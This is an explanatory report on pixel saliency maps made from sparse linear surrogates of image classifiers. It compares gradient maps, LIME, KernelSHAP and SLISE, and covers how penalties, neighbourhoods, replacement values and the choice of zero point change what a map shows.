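# Reading pixel saliency maps made from sparse linear surrogates of image classifiers

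## Image classifiers, linear models and saliency maps

A saliency map is a picture that marks how much each part of an image matters to a classifier's answer. The kind described here, one of many, comes from a linear formula with few non-zero coefficients, fitted to imitate the classifier's outputs near one image or on some subset of images. The map shows each coefficient at the position of its pixel or region, with one colour for positive coefficients, another for negative ones, and stronger colour for larger magnitudes. The method appeals mainly because people can read a linear formula but not a deep network. However, the map describes the formula, and it describes the network only as far as their outputs agree.

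### Images and classifiers as numbers

To a computer, an image is an array of numbers. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), gives the example of an 800 × 600 pixel colour photograph, which is an array of 800 × 600 × 3 whole numbers between 0 and 255, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. A grey image needs only one number per pixel. EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters used in this report's main worked example, has grey images of 28 × 28 pixels. Writing out the rows one after another turns each image into a vector (an ordered list) of 784 numbers. The vector keeps every value but not the layout, so recovering the picture means putting each number back in its original position.

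A classifier maps that vector to one probability per class, so a digit classifier outputs ten probabilities, which add up to 1. A neural network usually computes an unbounded score for each class, then converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. To study why a network labelled an image as a 2, one can keep the probability of "2" and combine the other nine digits into "not 2".

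Probabilities are awkward to approximate with a linear formula because its output can fall below 0 or rise above 1. The usual remedy is to approximate the logit, log(p/(1−p)), where log is the natural logarithm. If p = 0.9, the odds are 9 to 1 and the logit is log 9, about 2.2. The logit is 0 at p = 0.5 and about 4.6 at p = 0.99, so moving from 0.90 to 0.99 changes it slightly more than moving from 0.50 to 0.90. This matters for reading maps because, when the network is already confident, a pixel can have a large effect on the logit but hardly change the probability.

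### Linear models and their weights

A linear model multiplies each input variable by a fixed number and adds up the results:

g(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

The numbers w are the coefficients, or weights, and b is the intercept, the score when every input is zero. Li and colleagues work through an example with a four-pixel image whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. Their "cat" weights are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, with an intercept of 1.1, so the cat score is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4.0 + 1.1 = −96.8. The "dog" weights give the same image a much higher score, 437.9.

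The fourth pixel has by far the largest cat weight, but it adds only 4 points to the score because it is nearly black. The second pixel has a quarter of that weight but determines the result. A picture of the coefficients would therefore highlight different pixels from a picture of the contributions (coefficient times pixel value).

A linear classifier has one weight per pixel for each class, so the weights for a class can be arranged in the same grid as the pixels. In a University of Michigan lecture, Johnson (2019) arranges the four cat weights in a 2 × 2 square and calls the result a template. With real photographs, the templates look like blurred averages of each class. The horse template has two heads because horses face both ways in photographs and a linear model has only one set of weights for all of them.

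### The gradient map

A deep network has no single set of pixel weights to lay out. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, got round this with a standard piece of calculus. Close enough to any one point, a smooth function looks like a straight line or a flat plane. If S(x) is the network's score for a class and x₀ is the image in question, the first-order Taylor approximation is

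S(x) ≈ S(x₀) + wᵀ(x − x₀)

where w is the gradient, the list of derivatives of S with respect to each pixel, taken at x₀. Collect the constants and this is a linear model wᵀx + b, with b = S(x₀) − wᵀx₀. Backpropagation, the routine that computes derivatives during training, delivers w in a single pass if one runs it all the way down to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues then put the entries of w back into the image grid.

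They also took absolute values, and for colour images they kept only the largest of the three channel values at each position. Their map therefore ranks pixels by how sensitive the score is to them, but doesn't show whether increasing a pixel value would raise or lower the score. This was fine for their purpose, which was to find objects. With a segmentation step added, the maps gave a top-5 error of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, using a network trained only on image labels. The winner, which was trained for localisation, had an error of 29.9%. This is decent evidence that large gradients tend to fall on the object, but much weaker evidence about why the network gave its answer.

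Many later methods share this starting point. The survey *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) groups a family of gradient techniques under "linearization" because each replaces the network with wᵀx + b, and they differ in how they obtain w.

A gradient is limited because it describes the classifier at only one point. Lipton (2016) warned in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. A gradient can also be zero even when a feature determines the class. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) describes three clusters of points in a row, with the middle one in a different class from its neighbours. Horizontal position completely determines the class, but the class probability peaks at the centre of the middle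 cluster, so every derivative there is zero and the explanation is blank.

### Surrogates fitted to a set of inputs

The alternative is to run the classifier on a set of inputs and fit a linear model to its outputs. This linear model is a surrogate, a simple model that approximates the outputs of a complex one. The inputs used to fit the surrogate are its neighbourhood. Its fidelity is how closely its outputs match the classifier's over a stated set of inputs.

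A gradient map and a linear surrogate can give very different results for the same pixel. Suppose an image has one pixel, with value x = 0, and the score is S(x) = x². The gradient there is 0, so a gradient map leaves the pixel blank. A least-squares line fitted to the scores at x = 0, 1 and 2, which are 0, 1 and 4, has a slope of 2, so the surrogate's map gives the pixel a strong colour. Both values are correct, but the gradient describes an infinitesimal change at one image, while the slope summarises the change across three. The slope is less sensitive to small fluctuations in the function, but it depends on which inputs are used for the fit, so a different neighbourhood can give a different map for the same network and image.

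A local explanation covers only one prediction, or the classifier's behaviour around one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity. A feature can matter a lot around one image but hardly at all over the whole dataset, or the reverse.

A linear model is sparse when many of its coefficients are exactly zero. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted sparsity because nobody can be expected to understand why a model made a prediction if hundreds or thousands of features contributed to it, even when every weight is visible. Lipton made the same point about linear models in general, arguing that a large enough one is less transparent than a compact neural network. This objection applies less to pixel maps, because people can take in 784 coloured squares much more easily than 784 printed numbers.

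To make some coefficients zero, the analyst adds a penalty on their size to the quantity that the fit minimises. The L1 penalty, or lasso, is proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, introduced it as a cap on that sum and observed that it tends to make some coefficients exactly 0. It does so because the penalty grows at the same rate however small the coefficient is, so a variable that barely improves the fit drops out. The L2 penalty, or ridge, is proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. It shrinks coefficients but usually does not eliminate them, because the penalty on a tiny coefficient is close to zero. Whether a patch of a map is blank or faintly tinted therefore depends partly on the analyst's choice of penalty.

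### From gradient maps to SLISE

Signed maps of digits predate the deep-learning boom. Baehrens and colleagues trained a support vector machine, then a standard classifier, on 100 images of 16 × 16 pixels to tell twos from eights. They drew the derivatives for individual digits, with black for negative and white for positive, and the maps highlighted the missing strokes that would turn a two into an eight. Their classifier gave no probabilities to differentiate, so they took the derivatives of a second classifier built to imitate it. This surrogate was not linear, and it disagreed with the original on 2% of the test digits. Baehrens and colleagues also discuss a different approach that other researchers were already using, which leaves out a feature and measures how the prediction changes.

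LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, divides an image into superpixels, which are groups of adjacent, similar pixels. It greys out random selections of them and fits a linear model to the classifier's responses. For Inception, Google's image network, the 2016 paper used the lasso to choose ten superpixels for each explanation and displayed those with positive weight. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) gives the software's default as weighted ridge regression instead. A LIME map made with default settings is therefore not sparse in the strict sense, and often looks sparse only because the display shows just the top few regions. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, also keeps or replaces parts of the input, but it weights the samples so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values, a rule from game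 theory for dividing credit among players.

*Sparse Robust Regression for Explaining Classifiers* (Björklund, Henelius and colleagues, 2019) introduced SLISE (Sparse LInear Subset Explanations), which uses images from an existing dataset instead of generating altered ones. It searches for the largest subset of the dataset on which one sparse linear model matches the classifier to within a set tolerance, while requiring the model to match exactly on the image under study. For EMNIST, the variables are single pixels. The team dropped positions with the same value in every image, such as the corners, which left 672 of the 784. A successor, *SLISEMAP* (2022), arranges many images on a plane so that neighbours share a surrogate. About four linear models were enough to explain reasonably well how a network distinguishes twos from threes.

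All of these methods are old for machine learning, but people still use the region-based ones. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) describes LIME, SHAP and a related masking method, RISE, as foundational tools for interpreting image classifiers. It tests on everyday photographs from ImageNet and cites work in ecological monitoring that explains predictions on drone images by replacing objects or background with realistic generated content. Much recent work focuses on this replacement step, because a photograph with grey holes in it doesn't resemble anything the network saw in training.

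Maps with one coefficient per pixel have been used on a narrower range of images. In *Explaining any black box model using real data*, Björklund, Henelius and colleagues (2023) applied SLISE to EMNIST digits and to images of particle jets, the sprays of particles produced in simulated proton collisions. They say that the method suits EMNIST because the digits are consistently centred and scaled. Each coefficient is tied to a position, but in ordinary photographs the same position may show an ear in one picture and sky in the next, which is the same problem that produced the two-headed horse.

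Their best-known example is a map of a handwritten 2, with a solid purple band along the bottom and an orange patch in the middle. A reader needs to know what the colours mean, how far to trust the map, and what it omits. Purple could mean that the pixel is dark in this image, or that a dark pixel there would raise the score for "2". How far to trust the map depends partly on whether the formula behind it would also predict the network's output for somebody else's 2. The map omits the network's internal steps, representing three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones with a single number per pixel.

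## How a sparse linear surrogate is fitted

SLISE fits its surrogate to real images, whereas LIME and KernelSHAP fit theirs to copies of one image with parts covered up. This choice can change which variable ranks as most important, and researchers still disagree about which approach is better.

### Preparing real images for SLISE

To explain why a network classified one image as a 2, the analyst first runs the network on other images of digits and records its outputs. The analyst ignores the true labels because the surrogate has to imitate the network, including its mistakes. Björklund and colleagues chose the images so that the network labelled half of them as 2s. If every digit were equally common, about nine in ten images would not be 2s, and a surrogate could match the network on most of them while capturing little about 2s.

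The 2023 paper scales pixel values to between 0 and 1. The scale matters because the penalties depend on the size of the coefficients. If pixel values ran from 0 to 255, a pixel with the same influence would have a coefficient 255 times smaller, and the penalties would hardly affect it.

The analyst then converts the network's probability of "2" for each image into a logit. Extremely confident predictions can cause problems at this step because their logits are large. For example, a probability of 0.999999 has a logit of 13.8. To limit overconfidence, Björklund and colleagues trained their network with label smoothing, which sets the training target for the correct class slightly below 1.

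The last step of preparation is centring. If x_k is the image to be explained and y_k is its logit, the analyst subtracts x_k from every image and y_k from every logit. The explained image is now a vector of zeros with a score of zero. A linear formula with no intercept gives zero for that vector whatever its coefficients are, so the surrogate always matches the network exactly on the explained image. In the original units it is

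g(x) = y_k + αᵀ(x − x_k)

where α is the list of coefficients. Suppose the network gives the 2 a logit of 3.0 and gives some other digit 1.2. The surrogate then has to account for a drop of 1.8 using only the pixels where the two images differ.

### The SLISE loss

No single linear formula will match a neural network on every digit. Ordinary least squares would fit one formula to all the images, and a few badly fitting images could change it a lot. SLISE comes from robust regression, a branch of statistics that fits data containing outliers by largely ignoring them. The outliers here are images on which the formula that works for the explained image doesn't match the network's output. In an older robust method, least trimmed squares, the analyst must decide in advance how many data points to keep. With SLISE, the analyst sets an error tolerance ε instead, and the number of images kept can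 vary.

Write r_i for the residual of image i, meaning its centred logit minus the surrogate's prediction. The subset S contains the images whose residuals are within the tolerance, and SLISE looks for the coefficients that minimise

Loss(α) = Σ_{i in S} (r_i²/n − ε²) + λ₁ Σ|α_j| + λ₂ Σα_j²

where n is the number of images in the whole collection. The last two terms are the L1 and L2 penalties, with strengths λ₁ and λ₂. The 2019 paper had only the first of them.

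With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, each image in S lowers the loss by 0.01, minus a residual term of at most 0.00001. Even if all 1,000 images had residuals of 0.1, the largest the tolerance allows, their residual terms would add up to only 0.01, about as much as one image lowers the loss. Ignoring penalties, fitting one more image therefore lowers the loss at least as much as any improvement to the images already in S. Images outside S add nothing to the loss, so a residual of 0.11 has the same effect as a residual of 50. With a very large ε, every image is in S and the problem becomes an ordinary lasso.

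S serves as the neighbourhood, but SLISE never measures how far apart two images are. A digit that looks quite unlike the explained 2 can still belong to S if the formula predicts the network's score for it. In Björklund and colleagues' 2019 example, S included a 1 and an 8. They note that S must contain images from both classes, because otherwise the coefficients can't show what separates 2s from other digits.

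The analyst chooses ε and the penalties. For the 2023 paper, Björklund and colleagues tried tolerances from 0.1 to 1.0. For each, they picked the λ₁ with the lowest average error in cross-validation, which fits the formula on part of the data and tests it on the rest. They then kept the tolerance whose subset came closest to half the data. For images they added an L2 penalty twice as strong as the L1 penalty, because neighbouring pixels often have similar values and the L1 penalty alone tends to favour one of them. The map of the 2 used ε = 0.6, λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 4.

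### From a convex problem to a step function

Finding the best coefficients means finding the best subset, and 1,000 images have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets. Björklund and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Their proof sets ε and the penalties to zero, which reduces SLISE's task to satisfying as many linear equations as possible in a set that has no common solution. That problem was already known to be NP-hard. No efficient algorithm for it can guarantee an answer within a certain factor of the best one, and the factor grows with the number of equations.

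SLISE uses graduated optimisation, which starts with an easy version of the problem and makes it harder in stages. The full problem is hard because a step function decides whether an image is in S. This function equals 1 inside the tolerance and 0 outside, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and can't show a gradient-based optimiser which way to adjust the surrogate. SLISE replaces the step with a smooth curve, σ(β(ε² − r²)), where σ(u) = 1/(1+e⁻ᵘ) is the sigmoid function and β controls how steep the curve is.

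At β = 0 the curve equals ½ for every image, so all images count equally and the problem reduces to a lasso. A lasso is convex, so an optimiser can't get stuck in a false minimum. The 2019 version stops at β = 30/ε². At that value, an image whose residual is 10% inside the tolerance has a weight of 0.997 and one 10% outside has a weight of 0.002, so the curve is close to a step function.

The algorithm runs as follows.

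1. Start from an initial set of coefficients, which in 2019 came from ordinary least squares.
2. Minimise the smoothed loss at the current β.
3. Raise β a little and minimise again, starting from the coefficients just found.
4. Repeat until β reaches its maximum.

SLISE chooses the size of each increase in β using a mathematical bound on how much the solutions to successive versions of the problem can differ. The bound assumes that the optimiser found the best solution at each stage, which nobody can guarantee once β is above zero, so the final S may not be the largest possible. In tests on synthetic data, SLISE reached a lower loss than the rival robust methods near the tolerance it was set to use, but this does not show how close it gets to the true optimum. Repeated runs ranked the pixels less consistently on EMNIST than on most of the other datasets in the 2023 paper, which Björklund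 and colleagues attribute to having too few images relative to the number of pixels.

### LIME's altered copies

LIME needs only one image and a classifier it can run many times. By default, the software divides the image into superpixels with the quickshift algorithm. Quickshift treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates (three for colour and two for position) and groups pixels whose points cluster together. *What does LIME really see in images?* illustrates this with a photograph split into 72 superpixels.

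LIME then makes altered copies of the image. For each copy it draws a mask, a list of ones and zeros with one entry per superpixel. A superpixel marked 1 keeps its original content, and one marked 0 gets a replacement value. In the 2016 paper that value was grey. The current default is the superpixel's mean colour. In images such as digits, replacing a patch of plain background with its mean colour changes nothing, so the patch's coefficient will be near zero however much the classifier depends on that patch being empty.

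By default, the LIME software makes 1,000 copies of the image, keeping or masking each superpixel at random with equal probability. The classifier has to process every copy. When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, explaining one prediction by the Inception network took about ten minutes. SLISE can instead reuse the same recorded classifier outputs for every image it explains.

Copies that keep more of the original get more weight in the fit. If t is the fraction of superpixels replaced, the default weight is

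π = exp(−(1 − √(1−t))² / 0.125)

This gives a weight of 0.98 when a tenth of the superpixels are replaced, 0.50 when half are, and 0.02 when nine tenths are. Images close to the original therefore get the most weight, but the coin tosses rarely produce them. With 100 superpixels, nearly every copy has between 40 and 60 replaced, and a batch of 1,000 will usually contain none with fewer than 30. LIME's "local" neighbourhood thus consists mostly of images with about half their content missing.

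The next step is a weighted regression. LIME chooses the intercept b and coefficients w that minimise

Σ π_i (f(x_i) − b − Σ_j w_j z_ij)² + penalty

where f(x_i) is the classifier's output for copy i, usually the probability itself with no logit transformation, and z_ij is 1 if that copy keeps superpixel j. Nothing here forces the surrogate to match the classifier on the unaltered image, as SLISE's centring does.

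Ribeiro and colleagues wanted at most K non-zero coefficients. Finding the best K superpixels directly would take too long, so they used a shortcut. They ran the lasso with a gradually weaker penalty until K superpixels had entered the formula, then refitted those K by least squares, which undoes the lasso's shrinkage. With 1,000 copies and about 100 superpixels, the ridge penalty that the software uses by default is too weak to matter much, according to *What does LIME really see in images?*

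Because the masks are random, two runs on the same image give somewhat different coefficients. The same paper proves that the coefficients converge as the number of copies grows. But its bound on the number needed rises with the seventh power of the number of superpixels, so in practice it doesn't guarantee that 1,000 copies are enough.

### How KernelSHAP changes the weights and constraints

KernelSHAP uses the same kind of masks and regression. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) expresses both methods as one formula with different weights and penalties, and uses either as the starting point for a newer technique.

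KernelSHAP drops the penalty altogether. With M superpixels, of which a mask keeps s, the weight is

π = (M − 1) / (C(M,s) · s · (M − s))

where C(M,s) is the number of different masks that keep exactly s superpixels. For M = 10, a mask that keeps one superpixel or nine has a weight of 0.1, and a mask that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014. LIME gives very little weight to copies with almost everything replaced, whereas KernelSHAP gives them as much as copies with almost nothing replaced.

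When s is 0 or M, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite, so the regression must fit those two images exactly. The intercept must equal the classifier's score for the image with everything replaced, and the intercept plus all the coefficients must equal its score for the original image. The second constraint serves the same purpose as SLISE's centring.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that with these weights the coefficients are Shapley values. A superpixel's Shapley value is the average change in the score when it is added, taken over every order in which the superpixels could be added one at a time. Lundberg and Lee also showed that only Shapley values have all three of these properties: they add up to the score being explained, they are zero for missing variables, and a variable's value never falls if the classifier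 changes so that the variable's effect is at least as large as before in every combination.

The choice of weights can greatly change the coefficients, even for the same classifier and the same masked copies. Suppose an image has two superpixels, and the classifier outputs 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. KernelSHAP's constraints make the intercept 0 and the sum of the coefficients 1, so by symmetry each superpixel gets ½. LIME's weights are 1 for the full image, 0.50 for each half-covered one and only 0.0003 for the fully covered one. The fully covered image therefore has almost no effect on the regression, which fits the other three almost perfectly. Leaving aside the ridge penalty, the intercept is about −1 and each superpixel's coefficient is about 1, twice its KernelSHAP value. This example is extreme because LIME's weights vary less among typical masks when there are many superpixels,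 but *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) also found that the two sets of weights divide credit for non-linear effects quite differently.

The exact calculation needs every possible mask. With one variable for each of the 672 EMNIST pixels, there would be 2⁶⁷² masks, so KernelSHAP uses a sample of them. Björklund and colleagues used 10,000 masks in their comparison.

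Lundberg and Lee's theorem applies once the score for each mask is given, so it doesn't determine what should replace the missing parts. Sarpong and Commey (2026) illustrate this in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* with the function x₁x₂ at the point where both variables equal 1. If the replacement value is 0 for both variables, each gets half the credit, but if it is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, then x₂ gets all of it.

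### Age or education

Björklund and colleagues argue for real data with a toy classifier. It estimates the probability that a person has a high income from two variables, each of which is 0 for low and 1 for high:

p = σ(−2.53 + 1.73·education + 1.26·age)

| | Low education | High education |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Old | 0.22 | 0.61 |

Björklund and colleagues imagine applying the classifier to the staff of a university department, nearly all of whom are highly educated, and ask why it gives an old professor a probability of 0.61. LIME ranks education first, as the formula does, while SLISE ranks age first. They consider LIME's answer misleading because education varies too little in this group to be much help in telling who the classifier will predict earns more.

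The classifier's logit in this example is already a linear formula, so without a penalty SLISE would fit every person exactly, with coefficients of 1.73 and 1.26, and would rank education first, as the classifier does. Adding an L1 penalty is enough to put age first instead. Suppose there are 1,000 people, of whom 500 are young and 20 have a low education, and let ε = 0.1 and λ₁ = 0.5. Including education allows SLISE to fit the 20 people with low education, which lowers the loss by 20 × 0.01 = 0.2, but it adds a penalty of about 1.73 × 0.5 = 0.87, so education drops out. Including age adds a penalty of about 0.63 but allows SLISE to fit nearly 500 more people, which lowers the loss by nearly 5, so age stays.

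Björklund and colleagues don't report the settings behind their result, and the default in the 2019 paper is no penalty. Rescaling the variables would also rank age first. In the same made-up department, the standard deviation is 0.14 for education and 0.5 for age, and the coefficients per standard deviation are 0.24 for education and 0.63 for age.

Both rankings are therefore correct. Switching someone's education from low to high would change this classifier's logit more than the same switch in age, but age accounts for more of the variation in the classifier's outputs among the people in the department.

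In 2019 Björklund and colleagues used LIME and SLISE to explain a logistic regression that classified film reviews as positive or negative. LIME picked out the word "street", which has a positive coefficient in that model but appears in only 2.6% of reviews. SLISE, with a penalty of 0.75, picked out "great", "fun" and "enjoy". LIME's explanation barely changed when they removed every review containing "street" from the data.

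### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers on Shapley values have debated the same question in more detail. The interventional approach, which KernelSHAP uses by default, fills in missing variables without regard to the kept ones, while the conditional approach uses values that occur alongside the kept ones. Lundberg and Lee defined their values in the conditional way, then assumed that the variables were independent to make the calculation feasible. That assumption is false for pixels, since a pixel in the middle of a pen stroke usually has dark neighbours.

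In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. Someone refused a loan wants to know what the bank's model responds to. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's variables by Shapley value, and reset the top-ranked ones to the average in turn. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model a variable's interventional value equals the amount the score falls when that variable is reset to the average, but that change is still what the applicant cares about. The conditional approach can credit a variable that the model never uses. In a mortality model that excluded body mass index, the conditional values gave body mass index some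 of the credit because it correlates with variables that the model did include.

In their other example, they use the model only to learn about the world. They simulated patients' responses to a drug as the sum of the activity of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise, and trained a lasso model to predict the responses. The lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, so it missed some of the 40. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of them, because these values spread credit across each correlated group. Training the model with both L1 and L2 penalties, as SLISE does for images, worked about as well and took seconds instead of hours.

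SLISE doesn't compute Shapley values, but it belongs on the data side of this argument. It uses only the network's outputs on real images, so two networks that agree on all of those images get the same map, even if they would respond very differently to other inputs. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, regard this as an advantage of the conditional approach. They trained a network to predict income from census data, then adjusted it to suppress its dependence on the variable for sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. The interventional value for sex fell to zero in the adjusted network, while the conditional values remained similar. An auditor who relied on the interventional values could conclude that the adjusted network treated men and women alike, even though its decisions had barely changed.

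Using only real data also has a drawback. If two neighbouring pixels have the same value in every image, regression on those images cannot determine which one the network uses. Covering each pixel in turn could show which, but the network would then be given images unlike any in the dataset.

### Are masked images a fair test?

The main objection to artificial neighbourhoods is that classifiers may behave erratically on images unlike their training data. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that grey or black patches are unlike the training data of most vision models, and that the shape of a patch can reveal the class, as when a grey patch has the outline of a bird. They instead apply the mask to the network's intermediate layers so that the network processes only the uncovered part of the image, and they report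 much better results with LIME than from black or grey patches.

Frye and colleagues show that when an interventional calculation fills the gaps in a handwritten digit with pixels from other digits, the results are jumbles that nobody would have written. Particle jets are even harder to handle because the brightness of a pixel represents energy, so painting pixels grey adds particles to the collision. In the 2023 comparison, SLISE was the only method that consistently found the pixels with the most effect on the classifier's output for jets. It did so even though the test inverted pixels, which also produces unrealistic images and should have favoured the other methods.

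Frye and colleagues also tried to measure how often such inputs lead to wrong explanations. They generated data in which 20 variables are normally all close to 0 or all close to 1, and created outliers by flipping the first five. They then trained a detector that identified every outlier correctly. A good explanation of an outlier should give the five largest Shapley values to the flipped variables. The interventional method failed to do this for a quarter of outliers when the data had the least noise and for two thirds when it had the most. The conditional method failed far less often. This is good evidence that artificial inputs can misrepresent why a case is unusual, but weaker evidence that they misrepresent the detector, because the detector did give those scores to the artificial inputs.

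The usual reply rests on that distinction. When covering part of an image changes the score, the covering caused the change, and the response is as much a part of the network's behavior as its response to any other image. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept this and add that a network trained on covered images would be a different network. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) notes that users and regulators may want to know how a deployed model handles hypothetical cases, including ones that could never occur.

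Hase and colleagues nevertheless think the reply is insufficient, because people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from its data. If the training data contained no masks, the model's response to one depends largely on accidents such as its random initial weights. Their example is a language model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. Replacing the word with a mask symbol leaves that symbol as the only input. The symbol never appeared in that training, yet the explanation depends on the model's output for it.

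One solution is to include masked inputs in the training data. In experiments on text, this made models much more robust to masking and reduced accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets. But it has to be done during training, so it can't help someone who wants to explain an existing network.

Researchers still disagree about this. In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey cite both sides and recommend that anyone who publishes Shapley values state which version they computed. They also argue that when two methods use different neighbourhoods or replacement values, differences between their maps reflect those choices and are weak evidence about the model.

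The neighbourhood can be chosen separately from the fitting rule. Björklund and colleagues applied SLISE's loss to LIME's masked copies, and this hybrid identified influential pixels better than LIME's own regression did. The hybrid would still favour the largest subset that the surrogate fits well, as SLISE does, but every image in that subset would be an altered copy of the original.

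## What one coefficient says about one pixel

The hybrid of LIME and SLISE uses SLISE's loss, but its coefficients have the same meaning as LIME's because its variables are masks, which record whether a region keeps its content. SLISE's own variables are pixel values. The two kinds of coefficient can differ in size and even in sign for the same pixel, and people display both as saliency maps.

### Three numbers from one formula

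Let w be a pixel's coefficient in a linear formula and x its value in the image. A map can show any of three quantities.

- The **raw-value coefficient** is w itself. It is the change in the score when the pixel's value goes up by one unit and every other pixel stays the same.
- The **contribution** is w·x, the part of the score that comes from this pixel. The contributions and the intercept add up to the score.
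- The **keep-or-replace coefficient** is the change in the score when the pixel keeps its value instead of taking a replacement value r. In a linear formula this is wx − wr, or w·(x − r).

Suppose pixel values run from 0 (white) to 1 (black) and the score is 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0x₃. The image (1, 0, 1) then has a score of 2.

| | Pixel 1 (black) | Pixel 2 (white) | Pixel 3 (black) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw-value coefficient | 2 | −3 | 0 |
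| Contribution | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep or replace with grey (0.5) | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Keep or replace with white (0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep or replace with black (1) | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The second pixel's coefficient can be negative, positive or zero, even though the formula and the image stay the same. Its raw-value coefficient is −3 because ink there would lower the score. Compared with grey, the pixel's whiteness raises the score, so the coefficient is 1.5. Replacing white with white changes nothing, so the coefficient in that row is 0. The ranking also changes, since the second pixel matters most in the first row and not at all in the second row.

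For a purely black and white image, such as a digit, grey replacement gives half the raw-value coefficient at black pixels and minus half at white ones. Inverting each pixel instead gives exactly twice the grey-replacement coefficients, because x − (1 − x) = 2(x − 0.5). Anyone who knows the image and the replacement value r can recover the raw-value coefficient w by dividing the replacement coefficient by x − r, except where x = r.

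For tabular data, Björklund and colleagues list both the coefficients and the contributions, which they call terms, but for images they show only the coefficients. In one tabular example, a neural network classifies particle jets from summary measurements. More particles would make a jet look more like the product of a gluon, but this jet has an average number of them, so its value on that variable is close to the zero point and the term is small.

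The coefficients also have different units in different methods. SLISE's surrogate predicts a logit from pixels scaled to between 0 and 1, so a coefficient of 0.5 means that raising the pixel from 0 to 1 adds 0.5 to the logit and multiplies the odds by about 1.65. LIME usually fits the probability itself, so a coefficient of 0.5 means a change of 50 percentage points in the predicted probability. Comparing colour strength between two such maps is meaningless without a conversion.

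### Is the weight itself saliency?

If the classifier is itself linear, its gradient is w for every image, so a 2, a 7 and a blank sheet of paper all get the same map. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, conclude that such a gradient can't be interpreted as saliency, which is supposed to pick out the parts of a particular image that matter. They attribute the problem to the fact that a gradient measures the effect of changing the image in any direction, including by adding ink where there is none, and in a linear classifier that effect doesn't depend on the starting image. They argue that deep networks have a milder form of the problem, which may be why gradient maps often show strong responses in irrelevant regions.

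Their alternative, which allows only deletions, multiplies each pixel by a mask value that runs from 1 (keep) to 0 (delete), then differentiates the score with respect to the mask instead of the pixel. For a linear classifier, this derivative is w·x, which is large only where the weight and the pixel value are both large.

The objection also applies to SLISE, though less strongly. SLISE fits a new formula for each image it explains, so two images can get different maps. But that formula also fits the other images in its subset, so the coefficients describe a rule that holds approximately for a group of images. It seems fine to call the coefficients saliency if this means "places where ink would change the score", but wrong if it means "the ink in this picture that produced the score".

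Switching to w·x would fix this but has a major drawback. If blank paper has the value 0, every blank pixel contributes nothing, however large its coefficient, so a contribution map of the handwritten 2 would not show the empty patch in the middle. When Björklund and colleagues compared several methods on the same digit, that empty space was the main feature in all the explanations.

### Which colour counts as zero

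The contribution equals a keep-or-replace coefficient with r = 0, so it depends on which colour the number 0 stands for. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) showed this in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, using a network trained on MNIST, the handwritten digits that EMNIST extends. They made a second network for images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so values ran from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1. They kept the same weights and adjusted the first layer's biases to cancel the shift. Both networks gave the same output for every digit and were 98.3% accurate. They had identical gradient maps but different maps of gradient times input.

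The same shift turns the three-pixel image into (0, −1, 0) and the formula into 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0x₃ − 1. The score is still 2, but the contributions change from (2, 0, 0) to (0, 3, 0). These are the contributions for replacing pixels with black, because 0 now stands for black.

A keep-or-replace coefficient is unaffected by the shift as long as the replacement value shifts too. Kindermans and colleagues confirmed this for integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight path from a reference image to the real one and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. Both networks got the same map when the reference was the darkest value in the dataset, but different maps when it was all zeros. The dark reference also failed under a more elaborate shift, in which they added a checkerboard to every image and adjusted the biases to compensate. The predictions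 stayed the same, but a checkerboard appeared in the map of a digit.

Many image networks subtract the average pixel value from their inputs. A pixel of average brightness then has a value of zero, so a contribution map leaves it out.

More recently, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) measured how much w and w·x can differ in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*. They trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations that is chaotic in the way weather is. Because the equations are known, they could calculate the true gradients, the true gradients times the state, and the true path averages without using the network. Each group of explanation methods agreed best with the reference built for it. The correlation between the gradient group and the input-times-gradient group was close to zero (−0.08 to 0.02), and at most 0.35 with signs ignored.

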